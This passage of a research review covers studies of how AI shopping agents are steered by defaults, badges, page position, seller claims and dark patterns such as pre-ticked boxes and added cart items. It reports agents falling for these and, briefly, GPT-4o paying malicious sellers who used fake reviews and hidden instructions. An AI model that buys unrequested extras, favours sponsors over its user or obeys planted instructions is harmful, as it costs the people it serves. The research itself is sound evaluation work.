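When the goal was vague and inspection was costly, the models often didn't request the package weight or the cents in the price. Weight matters because an agent that checks only prices would buy a 250 g packet at $8 over a 500 g packet at $12, although the small packet costs $3.20 per 100 g and the large one costs $2.40. Putting dollars and cents in separate fields is artificial, so Wadi and Ma repeated part of the experiment with the whole price in one field, where models could still leave out the weight.

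Agents that missed the better unit price did not necessarily make a mistake. Few shoppers would pay $10 to learn the weight of a packet of coffee, and if the user was paying the fee, skipping it was in the user's interest. When the goal was specific, most agents still found the lowest unit price even though every detail cost $10, so cost alone did not stop them from looking. The fee mattered most when the user had not made clear whether the detail was important, and short requests leave many such things unstated.

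Nordqvist mentions no preselected coffee, so Tool-Lab shows that agents inspect less when inspecting takes more effort, but not that they keep defaults to save effort. In Halimeh and colleagues' grocery shop, keeping the preselected milk did save a click, and an agent could finish sooner by keeping all six defaults.

Saving effort can't explain at least some default effects. In the extraction game, many models followed the prefilled number even though writing 26 takes no more work than writing 11. With reasoning switched off, the GPT models also had no deliberation to save.

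GPT-4o Mini's play in the basket game is also hard to explain by a tendency to save effort. In Cherep and colleagues' games, it overspent on information when no default basket was offered, yet always ended up with the default when one was. If it had been saving effort, it would have spent little on information in both cases. The explanation fits GPT-3.5 Turbo better, since that model uncovered almost nothing even without an offer.

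### Results that fit more than one explanation

Defaults had a weaker effect on average in both of Montero-Porras and colleagues' games when models were told they could choose freely. Compliance and inference both predict this. If a model treats the prefilled number as an instruction, it now has permission to ignore it. If it treats the number as a recommendation, it can infer that someone who writes "select whatever number you prefer" is unlikely to be recommending one.

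The effect of reasoning in the grocery shop is just as ambiguous. Saved effort explains why high reasoning effort weakened the default, because an agent that has already deliberated has less effort to save. It doesn't explain why the customer-satisfaction label became more effective. Inference could explain both results, because a satisfaction rating gives more information about the product than an unexplained tick.

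Defaults had less effect on larger models, while the satisfaction label had more. The default multiplied the odds of choosing a product by about 16 in the smaller models and 5 in the larger ones, and the label multiplied them by about 18 and 108. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at forming their own preferences, which then compete with the default. They treat this comparison as tentative because they did not plan it in advance. They also point out that the agents lack the mental limits that psychologists usually use to explain such effects in people, and they suspect training data, learned shortcuts and alignment training instead.

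A small change to the shop would separate some of the explanations. If agents had to click once to confirm any product, including the preselected one, any remaining default effect could not come from saving clicks. The researchers could then tell the agents that a coin toss had chosen each preselection, so the agents would have no reason to infer anything from it. Imitation and compliance would remain as explanations. Comparing base and tuned models could help tell them apart, though base models are poor at operating a browser.

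### Random and hostile defaults

A model is wrong to follow a default when it knows that the default carries no information, or that whoever set it wants something the user doesn't. Jhang tested the first case on judgments. The newest models responded to an independent adviser but hardly at all to a default they knew to be random, as a model reasoning sensibly would. We don't yet know whether agents would do the same when they have to act.

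Weaker models can fail the test badly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, and in some prompts attributed the hint to a dog. Qwen 3.5 2B, a very small model, wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." A dog knows nothing about the answer, so its hint isn't evidence, and the word "must" suggests that the model read the hint as an order. The study treats the source of a hint and the model's confidence without it as factors that should determine how much the hint influences the model's answer.

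A random default is a less demanding test than it sounds. In the phone-plan example, accepting a random default is worth €22, the same as picking another plan unseen, so an agent that uses the default to break a tie loses nothing. It makes a mistake only if it had a reason to prefer another plan or had the resources to compare the plans.

Hostile defaults are a stricter test, because even choosing at random does better than accepting the default. People have some defence against them because they consider other people's incentives. *Under the Influence* (2026), which tests whether language model agents are similarly vigilant, reviews evidence for this. For example, people find scientific research less credible when they learn that a private company paid for it. None of the default experiments described so far told a model that whoever set the default would profit from a bad choice. Websites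 seldom disclose this either. An airline doesn't print its commission next to the insurance box, so an agent would have to work out for itself who profits when the box is ticked.

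## How shop pages steer agents through position, badges and claims

Most shop pages preselect nothing, but platforms and sellers can still influence what an agent buys. The platform decides which products appear at the top and which carry a badge, and each seller writes a title and makes claims about the product. Two experiments from 2025 randomly varied these features and found large effects on agents' choices. Many of the products were about equally good, so a large effect did not always mean a bad purchase.

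### A mock shop with eight products

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They took eight Amazon listings in each of eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines, and displayed each category as a grid of two rows and four columns. The agent received a screenshot of the grid and had to buy a good product for someone who had given no requirements. It could not open product pages or read reviews.

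For each category, the researchers made 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products and randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also labelled one to four products "Sponsored". Another product got an "Overall Pick" badge, which looks like a recommendation from the shop, and another got a warning that only a few were left. Chance decided which products got a badge, so those products were no better on average than the rest, and any difference in sales came from the badge.

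The main tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which each made almost 4,000 purchases. The researchers left out reasoning models because they considered them too slow for shopping, so the results describe fast agents from 2025.

To separate the influences, they fitted a conditional logit, a standard model of how buyers choose from a set of products. It gives each product a utility, which measures how attractive the product is to the agent:

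Utility = position + badges + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(number of reviews) + θ + ε

The position term adds one coefficient if the product is in the top row and another for its column. The coefficients for the bottom row and the fourth column are set to zero. The badge term adds a coefficient for each badge or label the product carries. Price and number of reviews enter as natural logarithms, so a 10% price rise lowers utility by the same amount for a stapler as for a washing machine. The constant θ differs by product and covers what the researchers did not vary, such as the brand and the photo. The last term, ε, is random noise.

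If V is a product's utility without the noise, the probability that the agent buys product j is

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / (exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) + … + exp(V₈))

A feature that adds b to a product's utility multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(b). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge has a coefficient of 1.060, so it multiplies the odds by exp(1.060), or 2.89. A product chosen 10% of the time without the badge has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The badge raises those odds to 0.321, which is a probability of 0.321/1.321, or 24.3%.

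The same coefficients show what the badge is worth in money. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient is −1.623, so multiplying the price by λ cancels out the badge when 1.623 × ln λ = 1.060, which gives λ = 1.92. A seller whose €10 mousepad received the badge could raise the price by 92%, to about €19.20, and sell as many as at €10 without the badge. The researchers seldom changed a price that much (about 95% of their changes fell between −44% and +80%), so this figure depends on the formula holding at the edge of the data.

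### Badges and "Sponsored" labels

Shops may start serving agents structured data instead of web pages, so Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a plain list of the eight products and their attributes, without images. The table shows how often an agent would buy a product after one change to its listing, if the agent would otherwise buy it 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
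|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick", web page | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Overall Pick", data feed | 58.4% | 55.6% | 72.7% |
| "Sponsored", web page | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Sponsored", data feed | 5.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| Rating 0.1 higher, web page | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Rating 0.1 higher, data feed | 22.7% | 25.7% | 16.4% |

The badge effects persisted in the feed and were mostly stronger there, so they can't come from misreading a screenshot. They may be stronger because the feed lists each badge as a separate true-or-false field, which is harder to overlook than a small label on a picture. The low-stock warning, which shops use to hurry people, had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 on the web page and made Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to buy.

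Trusting an "Overall Pick" badge is sensible if the shop gives it to good products, which may be a reasonable assumption. Here the researchers assigned the badge at random, and the agents had no way to detect that. A real platform may also choose products for commercial reasons.

Advertising to agents can still be worth the money despite the penalty for "Sponsored", because an advertiser usually gets a better position along with the label. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to a product's utility, while the label subtracts only 0.135. Together they would raise a 10% share to about 25%, compared with only about 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent's response to an advertisement also depends on who deploys the agent. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes flight-booking tests in which the platform's interests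 conflicted with the user's, and 15 of 23 models favoured a costlier sponsored option more than half the time.

### Position on the page

If all eight products were identical, an agent without a position effect would buy the product in each position 12.5% of the time. The next table shows the percentages that the coefficients imply.

| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
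| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models chose products in the top row more often, but the columns they favoured differed. The top left corner was by far the best position for selling to GPT-4.1 but below average for Claude Sonnet 4. No single layout could therefore promote a product to every agent, but a platform could do so by detecting which model was visiting and arranging the page accordingly.

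Position mattered in the data feed too. Moving a product from last to first on the list multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 7.5 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.9 for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third place.

In September 2025, the researchers tried to reduce the effect of position by telling the agent not to be influenced by it. They also tried adding the sentence "The user is price sensitive." The table converts their coefficients into money, as in the badge example. It shows how much more a product could cost in the top row and still sell as often as it would in the bottom row.

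| Added instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +105% | +97% | +40% |
| Ignore position | +80% | +75% | +23% |
| Ignore position, and the user is price sensitive | +11% | +7% | −3% |

Telling the agents to ignore position left most of its effect in place. Allouah and colleagues report no significant change in position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, although Claude Sonnet 4's top-row coefficient fell from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of more than three times the standard error of the difference. The sentence about price had a much larger effect. It made the agents so sensitive to price that a small markup offset the advantage of the top row, and it almost entirely removed the effect of "Overall Pick" on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1.

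The researchers conclude that the position effect persists despite prompting, and the coefficients support this. But a user who cares about price would lose much less from the effect once the agent has been told that price matters. The first row of the table partly reflects how little weight the agents gave to price when nobody had mentioned it.

### Different models, different best sellers

When the researchers shuffled only the positions of the listings, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time. Some products, including two of the staplers, never sold. If many people used the same agent, a seller could lose nearly all of its customers because of one model's preferences.

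These position preferences can change when a provider updates its model. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row (a coefficient of −0.071), while the release favoured the top row (0.586). A different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the best sellers, and a Kenmore washing machine's share fell by 25.6 percentage points, although no seller had changed anything. The release later changed again under the same name. Its top-row coefficient rose from 0.344 to 0.659 in the full statistical model between August and September 2025, while those of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 stayed about the same.

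A later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Position effects again differed between models, the "Sponsored" label lowered sales, and endorsement by the platform raised them.

Agents can often choose the same product as at least one other agent and still differ in what they buy most often, as they did in ACES. EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026) seems to conflict with that result. It describes tests by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which a product recommended by one agent was also the choice of at least one other agent 73% of the time. This measure makes agreement look strong because a single match is enough. If five agents chose at random from eight products, each agent's choice would match at least one other's 41% of the time.

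### Rewritten titles

Sellers write their own product titles, though they can't choose their position or award themselves an "Overall Pick" badge. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random in each category and asked GPT-4.1 to improve the product's title for an AI buyer. They gave GPT-4.1 a screenshot of the page, the product's real features and the sales of all eight products, and told it not to invent anything. They then tested the old and new titles on the same 200 shuffled pages.

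One product was a desk mat from Aothia. Its old title began "Aothia Leather Desk Pad Protector, Mouse Pad, Office Desk Mat" and mentioned only later that the mat was non-slip and waterproof. The new one began "Aothia Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof Mouse Pad". The new title raised the mat's share by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the buyer and by 5.3 points when Claude Sonnet 4 was. The 2-point rise with Gemini 2.5 Flash was not statistically significant.

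Across all categories, the average gain was 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These averages come from a few large gains, as three quarters of the combinations of product and buyer showed no significant change. To find the titles that work, a seller would have to test new ones on each model and repeat the tests after every model update, which is easy to do with software. The gains might also shrink if competitors changed their titles too, since the experiment let only one seller do so.

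A better product title can also help the buyer, because it puts useful facts where the agent will find them. Edited photos are harder to defend in this way. On the web page for the second experiment, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe separate work in which an image-editing model repeatedly altered product pictures until they looked plausible and sold better. The edits changed the choices of both people and models that process images.

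### Changing one line on a real product page

The second experiment used ABxLab, a program that sits between a website and an agent. When the agent opens a page, ABxLab fetches it, makes the changes listed in the experimenter's settings file, such as a different price or an extra sentence, and passes the altered page to the agent. The agent can't tell the page has changed. Researchers can therefore experiment on an existing website instead of building a mock one.

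Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran over 80,000 trials on 17 models. Three of the researchers had also run the basket games. In each trial, the agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put the best product in the cart. The products came from the same category, and they differed by at most 10 points out of 100 in rating and at most 50% in price. The agent read the pages as text and wrote out its reasoning and notes at every step.

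ABxLab inserted one of ten sentences under the title of one of the two products, or under neither. The sentences included claims that the product was a top pick of Wirecutter (a product review site), a best seller, a limited edition or "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". Two were negative, such as one stating that the product could not be returned, and the researchers counted these as nudges towards the other product.

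The trials took three forms. The first used the products' own ratings and prices. The second used pairs with equal ratings, and the third used those pairs with equal prices as well. The table gives some of the results in percentage points, with "n.s." for effects that were not statistically significant. For order, a positive number means the agent favoured the product it viewed first. An effect of 20 would mean that the agent bought this product 60% of the time and the other 40%.

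| Buyer | Higher rated | Cheaper: original / equal ratings | Nudged: original / both equal | Viewed first: original / both equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | 33 / 20 (n.s.) | 37 / 56 | −9 (n.s.) / −24 |
| GPT-5 | 62 | 25 / 76 | 13 / 53 | 17 / −5 (n.s.) |
| o3 | 78 | 15 / 83 | 8 / 48 | 13 (n.s.) / −4 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 34 / 75 | 31 / 56 | −2 (n.s.) / −47 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 32 / 53 | 31 / 62 | −10 (n.s.) / −40 |
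| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3 (n.s.) | −1 (n.s.) / 1 (n.s.) | 1 (n.s.) / 0 (n.s.) | 89 / 93 |
| People | 5 (n.s.) | 9 (n.s.) | 10 | 4 (n.s.) |

Most models seem to have followed a sequence of rules. They bought the better-rated product if there was one, the cheaper one if the ratings were equal, and the one with the added sentence if the prices were equal too. GPT-4.1 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, bought whichever product it was shown first.

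The Wirecutter sentence had the largest effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller claim. But a free second item is a real price cut and a ban on returns is a real drawback, so these hardly count as nudges. Cherep and colleagues checked whether agents valued the free item sensibly. With the original ratings and prices, the offer raised sales by 42 points for things people use up, such as cookies, and by 37 points for durable goods, such as mirrors and cameras. Few people want a second mirror, so the small gap suggests that the agents mostly responded to the words of the offer.

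### What the user says

In all of these trials the agent knew nothing about the user's tastes. The researchers then retested six of the models with one added sentence about the user. Telling the agents that the user did not trust expert recommendations removed nearly all of the nudges' effect and sometimes made the agents less likely to buy the nudged product. Agents told that the user valued such recommendations highly almost always bought the nudged product, with little regard for rating or price.

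Other preferences worked in the same all-or-nothing way. An agent that learned of a tight budget bought the cheaper product even if it was worse in other respects. Similarly, in the coffee test that Nordqvist describes, agents given a specific goal checked details that they skipped when the goal was vague.

This gives users and the developers who write system prompts an easy but imprecise defence. Someone who mentions a budget probably still wants a product that works, and a person who distrusts experts in general may want to hear about a safety recall. Users would also have to guess which tactics a seller will try.

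### Bias or a reasonable tie-break

An agent that knows nothing about its user has good reason to buy the better-rated product, and a careful human assistant might do so every time. Cherep and colleagues' description of the agents as "strongly biased choosers" is therefore too strong when applied to ratings. They point out, citing earlier work, that customer ratings often correspond poorly to objective measures of quality. That makes ratings weak evidence, but the pages gave the agents little better to go on.

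Another objection to the order effects is that their size doesn't measure harm to the user. If two products are equally good, an agent that always chooses by position will show a huge order effect without making a worse choice. Suppose two pairs of headphones are worth €50 each to the user and cost the same. An agent that always buys the pair it viewed last has an order effect of 100 points, but the user loses nothing. Suppose another agent is misled by a false claim in one purchase out of 20 and buys headphones worth €30 less at the same price. That effect is only 5 points, but the user loses an average of €1.50 per purchase.

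Much of the ABxLab data fits the tie-break account. Only four of the 17 models showed a significant order effect with the original ratings and prices, but 13 did when ratings were equal. Nearly all of those 13 tended to choose the product they viewed second, perhaps because its page was already open and buying it took no extra step. The nudges also worked best when ratings and prices were equal and little else separated the products. GPT-4.1 Nano is the clear exception, since it ignored differences that should have mattered.

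How agents break ties can still matter to sellers. If a million agents break ties in the same direction, one of two equally good firms gets all the business. Tie-breaking can also give sellers a reason to make false claims. It is sensible for an agent to choose between equal products by looking for an expert's recommendation, as long as such claims are usually true. But a seller can type one with almost no effort, and the agents in ABxLab had no way to check.

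Agents' weak response to the size of a price gap is better evidence of a harmful bias. In another test, the researchers varied how much cheaper one product was. The product sold more when it was cheaper, but once it was clearly cheaper, cutting the price further changed little. An agent that notices which product costs less but pays little attention to how much less could give up a large saving for slightly better ratings.

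### The comparison with people

Cherep and colleagues report that agents' responses were often 3 to 10 times as strong as people's. The human estimates are imprecise because they come from only 30 participants, recruited online, who made 50 choices each. Only the nudges had a statistically significant effect on these participants, so the data can't rule out that ratings influenced people much more than the 5 points in the table.

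People took part only in the original version, so there is no human comparison for the largest effects on agents, which occurred when ratings and prices were equal. In the original version, the four effects averaged about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models, or roughly two to four times as much.

Averaging over people also hides strong individual habits. Suppose one shopper always follows ratings, another always buys the cheaper product and a third always picks a favourite brand. Each is as rigid as o3, but the group will show only a moderate effect of ratings. A model answering the same question repeatedly is closer to one shopper than to a crowd, so comparing it with individuals would be fairer, though 50 choices per person may be too few for that.

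The difference still matters because a shop that sells to 30 copies of one agent can learn a single set of habits and exploit it, while 30 different people would each have their own.

### When one product is clearly better

Tests with a right answer avoid the tie-break problem. Allouah and colleagues ran such tests in ACES, showing models eight listings that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. The table shows how often each model bought one of the other seven.

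| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One rating 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 33% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 7% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 1% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Sometimes the models failed to notice a difference between the listings, and sometimes they noticed it but dismissed the lower price as a display error or an outdated listing. The researchers shuffled the positions here too, and the newer models still rarely missed a 10% discount, so position did not override an obvious advantage. The remaining mistakes cost little. An agent that misses a 1% discount on a €40 lamp 9% of the time costs its user less than 4 cents per lamp on average.

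Sumsub (2025), an identity verification company, summarises a Microsoft study that simulated a market with 100 buyer agents and 300 seller agents. The buyers tended to take the first offer that was good enough without comparing the rest, an order effect that loses them money if better offers come later. When sellers used manipulative tactics, including fake reviews, appeals to authority and hidden instructions, GPT-4o sent all of its payments to malicious sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

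Newer models still respond to a page's claims, as they did to the satisfaction label in Halimeh and colleagues' grocery shop. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, tested nine models in 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of the runs, but Claude Opus never did. If each model had the same number of runs, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average. The cost to a real user would depend on what the same product sells for elsewhere, since a shop can invent a discount on a fairly priced product.

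## Preselected boxes and other deceptive interface designs

A shop can also sell an extra by selecting it in advance, without claiming anything about it. If the airline ticks the €24 insurance box because many buyers will fail to untick it, the box is a dark pattern, an interface design that leads users to act against their own interests or intentions. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) also require the design to be deliberate and part of the page itself, which rules out clumsy forms and phishing emails.

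In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) sort dark patterns into five groups taken from earlier research. Obstruction makes a choice take extra work, as when a site puts "reject all cookies" behind a second menu. Sneaking hides something or adds something the user didn't request, such as a warranty in the cart. Interface interference makes one option more prominent or obscures what a checkbox does. Forced action requires the user to do something unrelated, such as create an account, before continuing. Social engineering pressures the user, for example with a countdown or a button worded to cause guilt.

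Preselection is a default set against the user's interests. The website ticks a box for insurance, a subscription or data sharing, and gains if nobody changes it. Cuvin and colleagues classify pre-ticked add-ons as sneaking, while Ersoy and colleagues classify data-sharing switches that are already on as interface interference. A result for either category therefore doesn't give the rate for preselected boxes alone.

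### What an agent reads

An agent can receive a web page in several forms. The page code (HTML) lists every element, but scaffolds often compress it. The accessibility tree is a simplified version of the page that browsers produce for screen readers. A preselected insurance box might appear in it as "checkbox, travel insurance, checked". A screenshot shows the page as a person would see it. Many scaffolds combine a screenshot with text and add labels to the buttons and boxes in the image.

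An agent can miss a preselected insurance box if the box is below the visible part of the page, or if the scaffold drops it while compressing the page's code. Even if the model's input includes the box, the model may not consider it when planning the next step. If it does, the agent still has to take an extra step to clear the box, although pressing "pay" would complete the booking whether or not the box is cleared.

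*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found that agents made different mistakes depending on how they read the page. Agents that saw only screenshots sometimes missed the faint close button on a pop-up advertisement, while Browser Use, an open-source scaffold that also reads page code, drew a label around the button. Browser Use did worse with advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, because its label could enclose the button but leave out the small word "Advertisement" above it. Claude Sonnet 4 declined preselected options 33% of the time in Browser Use and 19% of the time with screenshots alone. The reported error margins imply only about 30 trials for each, so chance could explain that difference.

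Ersoy and colleagues compared three agents with and without screenshots. All three completed fewer tasks when given screenshots. Browser Use and the academic agent WebArena also fell for dark patterns more often, while the commercial agent DoBrowser fell for them less often.

### Six agents and 16 patterns

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents on 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern. Four agents ran a general-purpose model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) in Browser Use. The other two were OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude computer-use agent, which the companies designed to operate a browser or computer.

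In the preselection task, the agent had to subscribe to a content creator's store. The page had already ticked a box that allowed the site to share personal information for advertising. All four Browser Use agents left it ticked. Operator and the Claude computer-use agent stopped to ask the user.

Of the 16 patterns, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each avoided 10 and fell for six. The Claude computer-use agent avoided 10, fell for two and asked the user about four. Operator avoided 11, asked about five and fell for none. The study reports one outcome for each agent and pattern, so it can't show how often an agent would repeat the same mistake.

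Some of the successes were probably accidental. In one task, an agent passed if it didn't buy the product whose description used emotional language. GPT-4o passed, but its stated reason was "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". Most agents identified only three or four of the 16 patterns as manipulative, and none identified more than six. An agent is much less likely to clear a ticked box by accident, because doing so takes a separate action.

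### Preselection on realistic pages

Guo and colleagues used a browser extension to insert dark patterns into 55 real consumer websites. They tested five agents on 313 tasks and gave each of 29 people a sample of those tasks. In one example of preselection, an add-on for $99.99 a year was already selected, and the buyer had to pick "No, thanks" to avoid it.

Cuvin and colleagues used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones, with 200 people for comparison. Their sneaking category includes pre-ticked add-ons, items added to the cart and fees that appear only at checkout. The table compares how often buyers accepted a preselected option in the first study with how often sneaking succeeded on generated sites in the second.

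| Buyer | Accepted a preselected option | Fell for sneaking |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67% or 81%, depending on scaffold | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 76% (computer-use version) | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 71% |
| o3 | Not tested | 50% |

People also did badly on preselection, which fits the long record of default effects in human choices. In Guo and colleagues' study, none of the differences between people and agents on preselection was statistically significant, though with such small samples the study could have missed a real difference.

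The two studies seem to disagree about whether dark patterns in general work better on agents than on people. Cuvin and colleagues found that the patterns on generated sites worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time and on people 31% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that people and agents avoided dark patterns at similar overall rates (68% for people and 62% to 68% for agents). Much of the disagreement comes from patterns that apply open pressure. Claims about what other customers were doing swayed GPT-5 in 89% of the relevant tasks in the first study, but GPT-5 resisted them 93% of the time in the second. In the second study's example, the claim promoted a free trial next to a "No, thanks" button, so the agent could decline something outside its task. A claim about which air fryer is popular is harder to ignore, because the agent has to choose an air fryer anyway.

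These preselection results are better evidence of harm than the grocery experiment, where either carton of milk would do. An add-on that the user didn't request costs them money. Some users might want it, but the agent has no reason to assume so.

### Capable agents and combined patterns

Ersoy and colleagues built an online shop, a news site, a music service and a health portal, with 14 dark patterns they could switch on and off. Six agents using GPT-4o attempted tasks such as buying the best-reviewed water bottle or cancelling an appointment. In 88 scenarios with a single dark pattern, each run three times, the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern, a commercial agent, with Browser Use at 69%.

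The agents that were best at completing tasks also fell for the most dark patterns. One reason is that an agent stuck before checkout can't buy the warranty that the shop added to its cart without asking. Among completed tasks, Browser Use still fell for the dark pattern 77% of the time and WebArena 22%, but WebArena may have completed mostly short tasks with fewer dark patterns.

The same problem affects Cuvin and colleagues' conclusion that more reasoning makes agents more vulnerable. When they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the share of tasks in which a dark pattern worked rose from 38% to 71%. But with the lower limit, the agent reached the user's goal in only 16% of tasks. In at least 46%, it neither reached the goal nor fell for the pattern, so some of its apparent resistance was probably a failure to complete the task.

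But reasoning sometimes backfired. With the lower limit, the agent dismissed a pop-up for "Air Fryer B" as marketing and later chose a different air fryer. With the higher limit, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the sales language as a sign that the product might be worthwhile and bought it. A more capable o3 setting neither helped nor hurt. These results combine all the deceptive patterns, so they don't contradict the grocery experiment, where high reasoning effort made some models less likely to keep a default.

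Agents generally did worse when dark patterns were combined. Ersoy and colleagues ran 79 scenarios with two to four patterns and found that task success fell and some patterns that had failed alone began to work. Browser Use ignored a political advertisement when it was the only dark pattern on a news site. When the researchers added three patterns that used pop-ups, it clicked "donate now" behind the pop-ups.

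The researchers also changed the appearance and code of one subscription pop-up. Replacing its text with pictures of the text, for example, made the buttons harder for agents to understand. Changes to the code cut Browser Use's task success by 83% and how often it fell for the pop-up by 42%. An agent that can't read an offer may be unable to accept it or get past it. Purely visual changes cut Browser Use's task success by 17% but didn't affect how often it fell for the pop-up.

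### Newer models and items nobody ordered

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 45 shopping tasks. In one condition, the site added an item, such as a donation, to the cart. This is close to preselection, although the agent has to remove an item instead of clearing a box.

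The agents received either a mild warning that websites might be untrustworthy or a set of explicit rules, including one to check before paying that the cart contained only what the user had requested. The table shows how often agents that reached the manipulated cart went ahead with the extra item, and how often they completed the task.

| Model | Bought the extra: warning | Bought the extra: rules | Completed: warning | Completed: rules |
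|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 11% | 53% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 27% | 49% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 14% | 42% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 19% | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100% | 26% | 17% | 10% |

The rules worked, but GPT-5.1 completed few of its purchases under them. It sometimes removed the extra item and carried on, which is what most users would want. A rule to remove unrequested items and continue might let agents complete more purchases, but Shi and colleagues did not test one.

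Rules were much less effective against a wrong total. When the site raised the total by 20% without explanation, GPT-5.1 paid it every time, even though the rules told it to check the sum. The other models paid 75% to 90% of the time. GPT-5.1 caught larger errors more often. An agent that can spot an extra item may therefore miss an overcharge that appears only in the total.

### Why the box stays ticked

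An agent may leave a box ticked because it didn't see the box, saw it but treated it as outside the task, or assumed the user wanted it ticked. These three failures look the same in a record of clicks.

Tang and colleagues tried to learn why the Browser Use agents acted as they did by asking them to write a reason before each action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 had noticed the advertising consent box, and one explanation was that it was "already checked, so I don't need to interact with that one". The researchers interpret this as putting the task ahead of the user's protection. But the written reason is also consistent with the agent thinking that the user wanted the box ticked and that the page had saved it a step.

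GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not show awareness of the preselected box, but they may still have noticed it. An agent's written reason may also be a justification that had little to do with its choice, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. Cuvin and colleagues sort failures into ignoring a pattern, trusting its claims and reasoning badly about it. Their "ignoring" group includes both agents that didn't notice an added donation and agents that didn't remove it, so we can't tell from this label whether an agent missed the box or dismissed it.

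Shi and colleagues' results suggest, indirectly, that agents buy unrequested cart items more because they fail to check for them than because they cannot see them. Explicit rules cut purchases of the extra item from 100% to between 11% and 27% without making it any more visible, so the agents could usually find it when they had a reason to look. In a further test, GPT-5.1 with the rules bought the extra item in 4% to 11% of cases, whether it received a plain screenshot, a labelled one or a screenshot with the accessibility tree.

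A more direct test could show agents the same ticked box under different instructions. After one run, the researcher could ask the agent which boxes had been ticked, without showing it the page again. In another, the user would say beforehand that they wanted no data sharing. If the agent can name the box but clears it only after hearing the user's preference, it probably saw the box the first time. In a third run, the researcher could tell the agent that the website had ticked the box and the user had never seen it. If that alone made agents clear the box, they had likely left it ticked before because they mistook the tick for the user's choice.

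The remedies differ too:

| What went wrong | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|
| The agent did not see the box | List every preselected option in the text the model receives, or have a second model point it out |
| It treated the box as outside the task | Tell it to review extras and permissions before submitting, and to remove those the user did not request |
| It took the tick for the user's wish | State who set the option, and use the user's known preferences or ask |

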